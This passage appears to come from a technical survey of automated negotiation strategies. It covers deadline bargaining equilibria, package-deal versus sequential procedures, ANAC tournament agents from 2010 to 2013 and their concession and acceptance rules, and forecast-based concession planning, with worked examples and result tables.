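3. In round 1, they have 1 to share. The buyer offers the seller 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

The seller accepts a price of 0.09 in the first round, because it can get no more by waiting. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, give the general result. With n rounds, the agent that makes the first offer gets

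1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … ± δⁿ⁻¹

| Rounds | First proposer's share, δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Without discounting, whoever makes the last offer gets everything. Discounting weakens that advantage, because a distant last offer is worth little.

Discounting also explains why the agents agree early. The proposer in round 1 offers its opponent what the opponent could get by waiting and keeps the 0.1 that a round of delay would have destroyed. If δ is 1, delay destroys nothing, so the proposer has no reason to settle now instead of later.

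The buyer offers 0.09 in round 1 and would offer 0 in round 3, so it would demand more as the deadline approached, which is the opposite of a concession curve. An agent following a 1998 curve offers its reservation value at the deadline, even if it moves last.

### Waiting for the first deadline

This calculation only works if both agents know when the talks will end. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, studied agents that keep their deadlines private and can make or accept offers at any moment. They proved that the only equilibrium outcome, often called sit-and-wait, is that both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent whose deadline it is concedes everything.

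An earlier compromise fails because offering one suggests an early deadline. Suppose each deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and a buyer proposes an even split. A buyer with a deadline above 50 would probably outlast the seller, so it would not propose this. The seller concludes that the buyer's deadline is below 50, and refuses unless its own is below 25. But a buyer with a deadline above 12.5 would probably outlast any seller that accepts, so it should not have made the offer either. The same reasoning then applies at 12.5 and at every lower figure, until no one would propose or accept a split.

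Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases neither impatience nor risk aversion changes this outcome. They also designed a protocol that produces the same outcome and gives each agent a strategy that is best whatever the other does.

The sit-and-wait strategy resembles an extreme Boulware curve, but agents using it also know how much there is to share. In the earlier case of unequal deadlines, two Boulware agents failed to agree because the buyer was still offering 0.02 when the seller dropped to its minimum of 0.4. A buyer that knows the seller's minimum accepts 0.4 at once, since it cannot get a lower price.

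### When each curve is best

*An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (2004), by the same three researchers as the 2006 paper, applies this kind of reasoning to the 1998 curves. Each agent has private beliefs about its opponent's deadline and reservation price. Some agents gain from delay, such as a seller that would rather provide a service later, and others lose from it. The table shows the best plan for a buyer that will pay up to 0.6 and believes the seller's minimum is 0.4.

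| Seller's deadline | Buyer gains from delay | Buyer loses from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly earlier | Hold firm, offer 0.4 near the seller's likely deadline and go no higher | Offer 0.4 at once and go no higher |
| Possibly earlier | Do the same, but offer 0.6 at its own deadline if there is still no deal | Offer 0.4 at once, then 0.6 at its own deadline |
| Certainly later | Hold firm, then offer 0.6 at its own deadline | Offer 0.6 at once |

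The left-hand column uses Boulware curves, and the right-hand column starts with Conceder curves. In both, the buyer's target depends on which agent has the later deadline. A buyer with the later deadline never offers more than the seller's minimum, while a buyer with the earlier deadline has to raise its offer to its own limit. As in sit-and-wait, the agent with the later deadline gets all or nearly all of the gain.

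Time preferences matter more in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, an earlier paper by Fatima and her co-authors, than in Sandholm and Vulkan's model. The paper finds that two agents agree at the start if both lose from delay, and at the earlier deadline if either gains from it.

The buyer's beliefs about the seller's minimum price have to be accurate enough. If the buyer refuses to offer more than 0.4 but the seller needs 0.5, the talks fail even though the buyer would have paid 0.6. In the earlier paper's simulations, a buyer facing two possible seller minimums did better by assuming the lower one only if the probability of that minimum was above about 0.65. That threshold depends on the prices chosen for the simulation.

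### Several issues: all together, in parallel or one by one

With several issues, the agents also need a procedure for settling them. Fatima and colleagues compared three in their 2006 paper:

- In the package deal, every offer covers all the issues, and the opponent accepts or rejects it as a whole.
- In the simultaneous procedure, the agents divide the issues into groups and bargain over all the groups at the same time, but separately.
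- In the sequential procedure, they settle one group before starting on the next.

A group can be a single issue. If it contains more, the agents treat it as a small package deal.

In the running example, suppose there are two rounds, δ is 0.9 and the buyer makes the first offer. In round 2 the seller would demand p = d = 1, which would be worth 0.9 to it after the delay. The buyer must therefore offer the seller 0.9 in round 1, and it wants to do so as cheaply as possible. For each unit of utility the seller gains on an issue, the buyer gives up

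buyer's weight / seller's weight

which is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for delivery and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for price. The buyer therefore concedes delivery first. Setting d = 1 gives the seller 0.7 and costs the buyer 0.3. The seller still needs 0.2, which the buyer has to provide through a price of p = 0.67. This leaves the buyer with 0.23. If the agents had settled each issue separately, they would have agreed on p = d = 0.9, which is also worth 0.9 to the seller but only 0.1 to the buyer.

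The same rule works for any number of issues. The proposer ranks the issues by its own weight divided by the opponent's and gives away the lowest-ranked first, until the opponent has as much as it could get by waiting. At most one issue is split between the two agents. This is exactly optimal when utilities are linear. The trade-off method of 2002, by contrast, is a search for similar offers that doesn't require knowing the opponent's weights.

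The next table gives the buyer's and seller's utilities under each procedure when the buyer makes the first offer on every issue. The simultaneous and sequential procedures treat price and delivery separately. The sequential one starts with price and gives each issue the full number of rounds.

| Rounds | Package deal | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.84 |
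| 3 | 0.91, 0.21 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.88, 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.72, 0.66 | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.72, 0.65 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.29 |

Neither agent does worse with the package deal, and Fatima and colleagues argue that this holds in general. The proposer gains because it can trade one issue for the other. The opponent can gain too, because it could make a similar trade on its own turn, and the proposer has to match what the opponent would get from that. With ten or more rounds, the result is close to p = 0, d = 1, which is worth 0.7 to each agent.

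The simultaneous procedure can waste utility because the agents cannot trade across groups. In a three-issue example from the paper, the first agent weights the issues 1, 2 and 3, and the second weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.25. They have two rounds, and δ is 0.5. If they settle the third issue separately from the other two, the first agent gets a utility of 3.75. With a package deal, it keeps all of the second and third issues and gets 5.125. The second agent gets 0.875 either way.

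The case against the sequential procedure is weaker, because the proof covers only the value that later issues lose through delay. If all the issues share one deadline, a later start can also change who makes the last offer. Suppose the agents in the running example have three rounds in total, settle price in round 1 and start on delivery in round 2, with the buyer making the first offer on each issue. The seller now makes the last offer on delivery and gets 0.59 overall instead of the 0.21 it gets under the package deal. The buyer gets 0.66 instead of 0.91, so the two sides would disagree about which procedure to use.

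Results from other models are also mixed. Fatima and colleagues cite Inderst (2000), who found the package deal best without deadlines, and Bac and Raff (1996), who found that the sequential procedure can be best when one agent is unsure how impatient the other is. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation*, a companion paper from 2006, finds the package deal best for both sides when each is uncertain about the other's deadline.

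### When the agents do not know each other's weights

The 2006 paper next assumes that each agent's weights come from a list of r possible sets. Both agents know the list and the probability of each set, but each knows only its own weights. In a variant, one agent knows both sides' weights.

The proposer works out the best package for each kind of opponent on the list, then sends the one with the highest expected utility. In one example, there are two rounds, δ is 0.5 and the proposer gives two issues weights of 1 and 2. It believes there is a 90% chance that its opponent's weights are 5 and 1, and a 10% chance that they are also 1 and 2. A package that either opponent would accept is worth 1.5 to the proposer. A package aimed at the likelier opponent is worth 2.4 if accepted, but the other opponent would refuse it and take everything in round 2. The riskier package is still worth 2.16 on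 average, so the proposer sends that one.

Each rejection rules out at least one kind of opponent, so the agents agree by round 2r − 1 or the deadline, whichever comes first. With five possible sets of weights (r = 5), they need at most nine rounds.

| | Package deal | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when weights are known | Round 1 | Round 1 | One further round for each group |
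| Latest agreement when they are not | Round 2r − 1 or the deadline | Round 2r − 1 or the deadline | A similar wait for each group in turn |
| Pareto-efficient | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Computation when weights are known | Issues × rounds | Issues in largest group × rounds | Issues in largest group × rounds |

Fatima and colleagues describe the package deal as Pareto-efficient even when the weights are uncertain, but this applies to the expected utility of each offer, not to the final result. In the example, the rejected proposer ends with 0 and its opponent with 1.5, whereas the cautious package would have given each 1.5 in round 1.

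Uncertainty about the weights also adds computation. For ten issues and 20 rounds, having five possible sets of weights raises the number of steps from about 200 to about 174,000, ignoring constant factors. A computer can handle that easily, but the work grows at least with the cube of r. If each of the ten weights could take any of five values, there would be almost 10 million combinations before rescaling, far too many for this method. Uncertainty about a deadline can take less computation. *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertain Deadlines* (Gatti, 2008) presents an algorithm for cases where only one agent's deadline is uncertain. With linear utilities, its running time grows with the number of issues times the length of the negotiation, regardless of how many deadlines are possible.

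The 2006 results extend only to a simple kind of interdependence, in which an agent's utility from one issue can depend on the difference between its share of that issue and its shares of the others. Total utility is still a weighted sum, although some weights may be negative, so the ratio rule and the running times stay the same. This does not cover nonlinear utilities, such as those of a buyer who cares about early delivery only when the order is large. Fatima and colleagues expect the timing results to hold for such utilities, but agents would have to approximate the best trade, and the package deal might no longer be efficient.

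### How much the agents have to know

| Model | Deadlines | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Package deal, full information | Shared and known to both | Both know all weights and discount factors |
| Package deal, uncertain weights | Shared and known to both | Both know the possible weights and their probabilities |
| Sandholm and Vulkan | Private, but both know the probabilities | Both know the total gain to be shared |
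| The 2004 curves | Private, with private beliefs | Private beliefs about the other's reservation price |

In an open marketplace, agents from different owners meet as strangers and lack most of this knowledge. Jennings and colleagues also quote the economist Ken Binmore's warning that a small change in the rules can invalidate a result. For instance, adding a third round to the running example raises the buyer's utility from 0.23 to 0.91.

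*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (*Econometrica*) allows for a small chance that an agent is obstinate. Rational agents then imitate obstinate ones and hold out, which would explain why many real deals come just before a deadline. If obstinate agents are very rare and never change their demands, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient each side is. For a single price with linear utilities, that solution is an even split, whereas sit-and-wait gives everything to one side.

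In 2004, Fatima and her co-authors raised a similar objection to earlier models, arguing that an agent learns about opponents from past negotiations, so its opponent cannot know what the agent believes. Their model drops the shared probabilities but assumes that both agents follow time curves and reach their reservation values by their deadlines, which an opponent that plays tit-for-tat may never do.

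The usual defence of equilibrium results is that they show what a practical agent should try to approach. Jennings and colleagues note that some heuristics approximate game-theoretic methods, giving up optimality for more realistic assumptions.

This defence is stronger for the choice of issue than for the pace of concession. An agent can use the ratio rule with estimated weights, and good estimates help it find efficient offers even if the opponent is not reasoning strategically. Waiting until the deadline is riskier because it works only if the opponent concedes in time. Boulware agents lost many deals this way in the 1998 simulations.

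## Tournaments from 2010 to 2013: firm and adaptive agents compared

Firm agents did better in the tournaments that began in 2010 than they had in the 1998 simulations. Many of their new opponents adapted to the other side's behaviour, so an agent that refused to concede could often wait for them to do so. A firm agent still needed a sensible rule for accepting offers, because an agent that waits too long gets nothing.

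### Rules and winners

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), research groups enter agents that negotiate with unfamiliar opponents. Two agents take turns making complete offers over several issues. Each has access to the full set of possible deals but only to its own utilities. The limit is three minutes of real time rather than a fixed number of rounds, so an agent that computes slowly makes fewer offers. The matches run on Genius, a software platform for building negotiating agents and running tournaments.

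Every agent negotiates with every other agent in both roles of each domain, and the agent with the highest average utility wins. Domains have ranged from three possible deals to 390,625. In 2011 the organisers added discount factors to some domains. With a discount factor of 0.5, a deal at the deadline is worth half as much as the same deal at the start. A failed negotiation was worth 0 to both sides in the first two years, but in 2012 the organisers gave some domains reservation values above 0.

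Williams (2012), in *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments*, gives the results for the first three years:

| Year | Entrants | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | Agent K, 0.766 | Yushu, 0.637 |
| 2011 | 18 | HardHeaded, 0.743 | Gahboninho, 0.728 |
| 2012 | 17 | CUHKAgent, 0.626 | AgentLG, 0.622 |

The scores are not comparable between years because the domains and rules changed. The 2010 figures also appear to use a different scale, since some agents scored exactly 0 or 1 for a whole domain.

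### How the winners conceded

Agent K calculated the mean and variance of the utilities it had been offered so far and used them to estimate the best offer it could expect from the opponent. It then lowered its own target towards that estimate as time passed.

HardHeaded relied much more on the clock. Baarslag (2016), in *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents*, describes it as a relatively simple and inflexible strategy whose designers had fixed its parameters in advance. The opponent's offers influenced which deal HardHeaded proposed at a given target, but hardly affected the target itself. Baarslag attributes its win partly to the number of other entrants that adapted to their opponents and so eventually met its demands.

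CUHKAgent held out for better offers until a time that it kept revising during the negotiation, based on the discount factor and how the opponent was conceding. To choose between offers, it estimated the opponent's preferences by counting how often each value appeared in the opponent's first 100 different offers.

Ignoring later offers helped because opponents usually begin with the deals they like best, and their later offers contain more and more values they care little about. Baarslag compared the opponent models of many agents and found that most became less accurate as the talks went on. CUHKAgent's model was the most accurate on average, but it did poorly against opponents that did not concede, because those opponents showed their favourite values later.

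Agents with Bayesian models, which had done well in the 2008 experiments, did worse in these tests than agents with no model, because their opponents did not concede at the pace the models assumed. Agents that used simple counting methods did nearly as well as an agent that knew the opponent's true preferences, so a more sophisticated model could improve the results only slightly.

### Measuring how far an agent concedes

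The final deal is a poor measure of how much an agent was willing to concede, since the talks may end early or fail. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, therefore looked at the lowest utility an agent asked for in any of its offers. Calling this m, they defined the concession rate as

CR = (1 − m) / (1 − f)

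Here f is the agent's utility from the opponent's favourite deal. An agent never has to settle for less than f, because the opponent would accept its own favourite deal at any time. The rate is 0 if the agent never moved from its best deal, and 1 if it conceded all the way to f or below.

One ANAC domain, Nice or Die, has only three deals. They are worth 1, 0.3 and 0.16 to one agent and 0.16, 0.3 and 1 to the other. An agent that proposes its favourite deal three times and the middle deal once has m = 0.3 and f = 0.16. Its concession rate is 0.7/0.84, or 0.83, even if it later returns to its favourite deal.

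To see how agents respond to different behaviour, the researchers tested each one against two simple opponents. Hardliner always asks for its best deal. Conceder Linear follows a linear curve (β = 1) down to its lowest possible utility. Neither reacts to the other side, so differences in the results come mainly from the agent under test. The researchers ran the 2010 entrants and some standard strategies in two domains and sorted them into four groups:

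| Group | Strategy | CR against Conceder Linear | CR against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm against both | Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| | Nozomi | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | IAMhaggler | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Exploits the conceder, yields to the hardliner | Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| | Boulware (β = 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| | FSEGA | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Yields to both | Agent Smith | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| | Conceder (β = 2) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
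| Matches the opponent | Simple tit-for-tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Baarslag and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the groups are arbitrary. The top four entrants of 2010 (Agent K, Yushu, Nozomi and IAMhaggler) all conceded little to Conceder Linear. No entrant matched its opponent.

The groups describe results, so an agent can belong to one without reacting to its opponent. Boulware follows the same concession curve against every opponent. It concedes little to Conceder Linear because the two agents reach a deal before its curve has dropped far, and it concedes everything to Hardliner because those negotiations last until the deadline.

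Baarslag repeated the test with the 2011 finalists, using all eight domains of the final:

| Rank and agent | Score in the final | CR against Conceder Linear | CR against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. HardHeaded | 0.743 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 2. Gahboninho | 0.728 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 3. IAMhaggler2011 | 0.683 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 4. BRAMAgent | 0.675 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 5. Agent K2 | 0.672 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
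| 6. The Negotiator | 0.671 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 7. Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.665 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| 8. ValueModelAgent | 0.607 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Against Conceder Linear, agents that conceded less got more utility, and the concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility. Against Hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to do better, since otherwise they got nothing, but the rate accounted for only 20% of the variation.

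The final ranking only weakly supports Baarslag's conclusion that a successful tournament agent should concede little, especially to a cooperative opponent. The Negotiator was almost as firm with Conceder Linear as HardHeaded was, but finished sixth. IAMhaggler2011, which used a statistical method called a Gaussian process to forecast its opponents' concessions, conceded the most and finished third. The finalists did not behave like Conceder Linear, so an agent's results against it were a poor guide to how well the agent would do in the final.

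### Nice Tit-for-Tat

Nice Tit-for-Tat was the main attempt to win the tournament by reciprocating. It imitates the opponent's concessions on the deal as a whole, and it uses an estimate of the opponent's preferences to decide how to return them:

1. It estimates the opponent's preferences from the offers received.
2. It looks for the deal with the largest Nash product, using its own utilities and its estimate of the opponent's, and treats this deal as the fair one.
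3. It measures, in its own utility, how far the opponent has moved from its opening offer towards the fair deal.
4. It moves the same fraction of the way from its own best deal towards the fair deal.
5. Among the offers that meet this new target, it sends the one it expects the opponent to like best.

In the running example, the fair deal is p = 0, d = 1, worth 0.7 to each side. Suppose the seller opens with p = d = 1, which is worth 0 to the buyer, and then halves the price to p = 0.5. This offer is worth 0.35 to the buyer, halfway from 0 to 0.7. The buyer therefore lowers its own target halfway from 1 to 0.7, which is 0.85. If it has estimated the seller's preferences correctly, it offers p = 0, d = 0.5.

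A buyer that imitates issue by issue would respond to the price cut by raising its own price offer from 0 to 0.5 and leaving delivery at 0. Both sides would be worse off:

| Buyer's reply | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue imitation: p = 0.5, d = 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat: p = 0, d = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Nice Tit-for-Tat can return a concession on price with a concession on delivery, which strategies that imitate the opponent issue by issue cannot do. But it measures the opponent's moves by its own utility, so a buyer using it responds fairly only if the seller makes concessions that the buyer values.

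In 2011 Nice Tit-for-Tat finished seventh of the eight finalists, though its score was only 0.01 below fourth place. Its failure to exploit conceding opponents may be part of the reason, but Gahboninho conceded slightly more than it did to Conceder Linear and finished second. Nice Tit-for-Tat also gave up most of its range to Hardliner, which made no concessions for it to copy. The tournament version therefore did more than imitate its opponents, so its result does not measure the effect of reciprocity alone.

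### When to accept

Agent Smith came last in 2010 because of a programming mistake in its acceptance rule. Designing a good rule is harder than avoiding such mistakes, because an agent that accepts early may miss better offers, while one that waits may run out of time.

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, tested acceptance rules separately from concession. They kept the methods that Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler used to make offers but replaced their acceptance rules. The modified agents each faced all seven entrants from the 2010 tournament in four domains without discounts. The opponents could not accept offers, so a deal depended entirely on the rule under test. The researchers compared 102 rules, running 2,520 negotiations for each.

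Failed negotiations count as 0 in the average utility:

| The agent accepts | Agreement rate | Utility per deal | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offer worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Any offer worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Anything after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| An offer at least as good as its own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| The same, with some tolerance | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
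| An offer as good as its next or, after 99% of the time, the best so far | 93% | 0.796 | 0.737 |
| An offer as good as its next or, after 98% of the time, the best recent one | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

The rule from the 1998 model, which compares the opponent's offer with the agent's own next offer, lost almost a fifth of the deals, because firm agents' offers may still be far apart when time runs out. Some tolerance helps, and the version in the table provides it by multiplying the value of the opponent's offer by 1.02 and adding 0.04 before the comparison.

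A fixed minimum is hard to set without knowing the domain. The best single value was 0.55 on average, but it was between 0.7 and 0.8 in a grocery-shopping domain. A low minimum makes the agent accept too soon when the domain has generous deals for both sides, while a high one prevents a deal in a competitive domain.

Under the best rule in the table, the agent estimates what it can still expect from recent offers. With 2% of the time left, or 3.6 seconds out of three minutes, the agent looks back over the previous 3.6 seconds and accepts the current offer if it beats everything received in that period. The period gets shorter as the deadline approaches, so the standard falls if the opponent's recent offers have been worse. Demanding the best offer of the whole negotiation is stricter and lost 7% of the deals.

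This rule raised average utility by about 12% over the 1998 rule without changing any offers. It also beat the agents' original rules, which averaged 0.737. The gain would probably be smaller in an actual tournament, because opponents can accept too. These tests also had no penalty for waiting, whereas a discount would make late deals less valuable.

Baarslag later used the same separation to build agents from three interchangeable parts: a rule for making offers, an opponent model and an acceptance rule. An agent based on this framework won ANAC in 2013.

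### Good deals, missed deals and the choice of opponents

The tournament agents usually found efficient deals, even without modelling the opponent. Williams ran the 2012 finalists against each other again, with an improved version of his own agent, IAMhaggler2012. Each agent's deals were on average between 0.015 and 0.022 from the efficient frontier on a plot of the two sides' utilities. IAMhaggler2012 picked its offers at random from those near its target, and its deals were about as efficient as the other agents' deals. An agent can make so many offers in three minutes that random search often finds a good trade.

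The efficiency of an agent's deals was a poor guide to its strength. AgentMR's deals were the closest to the frontier, but its average utility was 0.318, by far the lowest. When Williams raised the reservation value from 0 to 0.5, AgentMR's average rose from 0.19 to 0.44, while AgentLG's rose only from 0.59 to 0.63. AgentMR evidently failed to reach a deal much more often than AgentLG.

Williams also tested firmness directly with IAMcrazyHaggler, an agent that demands a fixed minimum and never concedes below it. When two copies bargained with each other, the number of domains in which they reached a deal fell quickly as the minimum rose:

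| Minimum demand | Domains with a deal, out of 24 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 | 0.645 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.539 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.249 |

The averages include the reservation value for failed negotiations. An agent with a minimum of 0.9 can do well against opponents that concede, but not against itself.

How fast an agent should settle depended on the discount. Williams's new runs covered 24 domains with three discount factors and three reservation values, for a total of 41,472 negotiations. AgentLG came first overall with 0.610, and the 2012 champion, CUHKAgent, scored 0.603. But different agents led at each discount factor:

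| Value left at the deadline | Best agent | IAMhaggler2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | IAMhaggler2012, 0.538 | 0.538 |
| 75% | AgentLG, 0.605 | 0.569 |
| 100% | The Negotiator Reloaded, 0.726 | 0.655 |

IAMhaggler2012 conceded sooner when delay sharply reduced utility. When two copies of it met, they finished after half the available time on average, compared with 76% for two copies of AgentLG. When the reservation value was 0.5, it ended 27% of negotiations early without agreement, because that value also shrank with time. An agent with a good alternative can therefore be right to reach fewer agreements. Without a discount, settling early lowered IAMhaggler2012's utility.

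Williams then examined whether the rankings would hold against different opponents by looking for Nash equilibria in tournaments of eight agents, each using one of the top three strategies. Over all the settings, the only equilibrium was eight copies of AgentLG. Without a discount, it was four copies of AgentLG and four of The Negotiator Reloaded. With the heaviest discount, there were two equilibria, one with only IAMhaggler2012 and one with only CUHKAgent, so the best strategy depended on what the other agents were using.

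This analysis covers only a few strategies in the ANAC domains, and researchers later disputed whether those domains were demanding enough.

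## Concession computed from a forecast of the opponent, 2011 to 2024

The best concession parameter β depends on how the opponent will behave, but in the 1998 model the designer must choose it before the negotiation begins. From 2011 onwards, several researchers replaced that choice with a calculation. Some agents forecast the opponent's future offers, some plan around the deals it is likely to accept, and others learn from practice negotiations.

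### Forecasting the opponent's offers

*Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents* (Williams, Robu and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that predicts how good the opponent's offers will become and uses the forecast to set how fast it concedes. It values those offers by its own utility function, so it does not have to estimate the opponent's preferences. In domains with a discount rate δ, a deal with utility u before discounting is worth u·e^(−δt) if reached at time t, measured as a share of the deadline. With δ = 1, a deal at the deadline keeps about 37% of its value.

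The agent works in a loop:

1. It records the best offer it receives in each ten-second window of a six-minute negotiation.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to these records. This statistical method gives a mean and a standard deviation for the value of the opponent's offers at every later time.
3. It finds t*, the time at which the opponent's offers should have the highest expected value after discounting.
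4. It chooses u*, the utility to ask for at t*. A higher demand makes a deal better but less likely, so the agent maximises u multiplied by the probability that the opponent will by then be offering at least u.
5. It lowers its target in a straight line from the current level to u* at t*.
6. It sends a random offer worth within 0.025 of the target. If the opponent has already offered something better than the target, the agent sends that offer back.

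The agent accepts any offer that meets its target. It repeats the forecast after every window, so its overall concessions need not follow a straight line. The paper's formula for step 4 uses the probability that the opponent will offer at most u, which would make the agent always demand a utility of 1. The surrounding text makes the intended probability clear.

Suppose δ = 1 and the forecast rises steadily from 0.3 at the start to 0.9 at the deadline. The discounted value (0.3 + 0.6t)e^(−t) is highest at t* = 0.5, when an offer worth 0.6 is discounted to 0.36. Waiting until the deadline would bring only 0.33. Without a discount, t* would be the deadline. If the forecast's standard deviation at t* is 0.1, a demand of 0.6 has an even chance of success, and the agent does best to ask for 0.48, which has an 89% chance. With a standard deviation of 0.05 it could ask for 0.51, so a less certain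 forecast leads to a larger concession.

A designer can also make the agent risk-seeking by raising every utility to a power r before these calculations. With r = 4, an offer of 0.9 counts about five times as much as an offer of 0.6. This difference outweighs the discount in this example, so the agent plans to reach agreement at the deadline.

In his 2012 thesis, Williams converted the forecast into a β for the 1998 curve:

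β = ln t* / ln((1 − u*) / (1 − u_min))

Here u_min is the lowest utility the agent will ask for. With t* = 0.5, u* = 0.48 and u_min = 0, β is 1.06, so the agent concedes almost linearly. If t* is the deadline, β is 0 and the agent would concede nothing until then. Early forecasts are based on very few offers, so Williams kept β between 0.01 and 2. The agent followed a linear curve for the first tenth of the time and phased in the calculated β over the next tenth.

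### How well the forecasting agent did

Williams and colleagues ran the agent against six entrants from the 2010 tournament. They used the three domains from that tournament, each with and without a discount, and repeated every tournament 20 times. Agent K, the 2010 winner, came second both times:

| | Risk-neutral version (r = 1) | Risk-seeking version (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Its average utility | 0.492 | 0.459 |
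| Agent K's average utility | 0.430 | 0.395 |
| Its normalised score | 0.846 | 0.887 |
| Agent K's normalised score | 0.688 | 0.665 |
| Score against a copy of itself, as a share of the maximum | 91.9% | 76.9% |

The normalised score rescales each agent's utility between the lowest and highest results in a domain. The risk-neutral agent's normalised score was 23% higher than Agent K's, but its utility was only 14% higher. The risk-seeking version got less utility than the risk-neutral one but had a higher normalised score, because its slow concessions reduced the other agents' utility even more. The risk-neutral version is therefore the better choice for an owner who wants a good deal, but may not be for one who wants to win a tournament.

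Much of the lead came from the largest domain, where no other agent got more than 62% of the forecasting agent's score. In the smaller domains, some agents outscored the forecasting agent by up to 16%. The test was also easier than a live competition, since the agent's designers could study the 2010 entrants. Williams, Robu and colleagues (2013) report in *IAMhaggler2011* that the agent finished third when it met new opponents in 2011. A later agent called Dragon used a version of the Gaussian process that needs less computation. Chen, Bou Ammar and colleagues report in *Automated Negotiation Based on Sparse Pseudo-Input Gaussian Processes* that Dragon outperformed agents from the 2011 and 2012 tournaments.

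### The best prices for a fixed number of offers

Forecasting an opponent by fitting a curve to its offers works when the two agents exchange thousands of them. An agent that can make only five or ten offers has too few observations to do this, but it can plan its offers in advance from its beliefs about what the opponent will accept.

*Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a house seller who opens at $300,000 and would accept as little as $250,000. The seller's utility rises from 0 at $250,000 to 1 at $300,000. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between those prices.

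With one offer left, the seller should ask for $275,000. The buyer accepts with a probability of 0.5, which gives an expected utility of 0.25. With two offers left, a rejection is less serious because the seller still expects 0.25 from the last round. The seller can therefore ask for more. In general, if the remaining rounds are worth U, the best demand is

(1 + U) / 2

which is 0.625 here, or $281,250. Working backwards in this way gives a complete concession curve before the talks start.

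The calculation leaves out something important. It treats the buyer's answers as independent, as though the buyer drew a new limit in every round. If the limit stays the same, a buyer who rejects $281,250 has a limit below that price, and the chance that she accepts $275,000 falls from 50% to 20%. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that their seller overestimates its expected utility because it learns nothing from rejections. The last two columns of this table show how large the error is when the buyer's limit is fixed:

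| Offers available | First price | Expected utility in the model | Actual average for this plan | Average for the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $275,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | $281,250 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | $288,754 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 10 | $293,055 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 100 | $299,060 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Even a seller who knew the buyer's limit would average only 0.5, so the predicted 0.96 is impossible. The best plan lowers the price in equal steps, as the linear tactic does. With two offers, the prices are $283,333 and $266,667. The model's seller never goes below $275,000, so it loses half of all buyers, however many offers it can make. A seller making 100 offers in equal steps would reach a deal 99% of the time.

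In tests, however, the model's firm plan earned more than any other strategy at every deadline from 1 to 100 rounds. The researchers compared it with six strategies: the top three agents from the 2012 tournament, a Boulware strategy, a Conceder strategy and a random one. They used the same six as opponents, letting them accept or reject offers but ignoring their counter-offers. The lead was largest with a single round, when the other agents still asked for nearly everything. Many of these opponents lower their demands over time, so they may accept later after an early rejection. This probably favoured a firm seller. The researchers did not test a linear curve.

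### Choosing among several deals

With several issues, the agent has to choose deals as well as prices. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, solved this problem for any finite list of deals, given the agent's estimate of the chance that the opponent accepts each one. In the running example, suppose the buyer is considering three offers:

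| Buyer's offer | Buyer's utility | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, d = 1/3 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 |
| p = 0, d = 1 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.35 |
| p = 3/7, d = 1 | 0.4 | 90% | 0.36 |

If there is only one round, the buyer should make the safest offer, worth 0.4. With two rounds it should first try the offer worth 0.7 and keep the safe one for last. Its expected utility is then

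0.35 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.53

Starting with the 0.9 offer would bring the buyer only 0.47 if the safe offer came next, and 0.46 if the middle one did.

The order also matters, because sending the safe offer first and the middle one second would give 0.395. It changes the outcome only when the seller would accept either offer, since the buyer then gets whichever it sends first. Baarslag and colleagues call the general result the Concession Lemma. Whatever the acceptance probabilities are, each offer in the best sequence is worth no more to the agent than the one before. Conceding is therefore optimal under this model even if the opponent never reciprocates.

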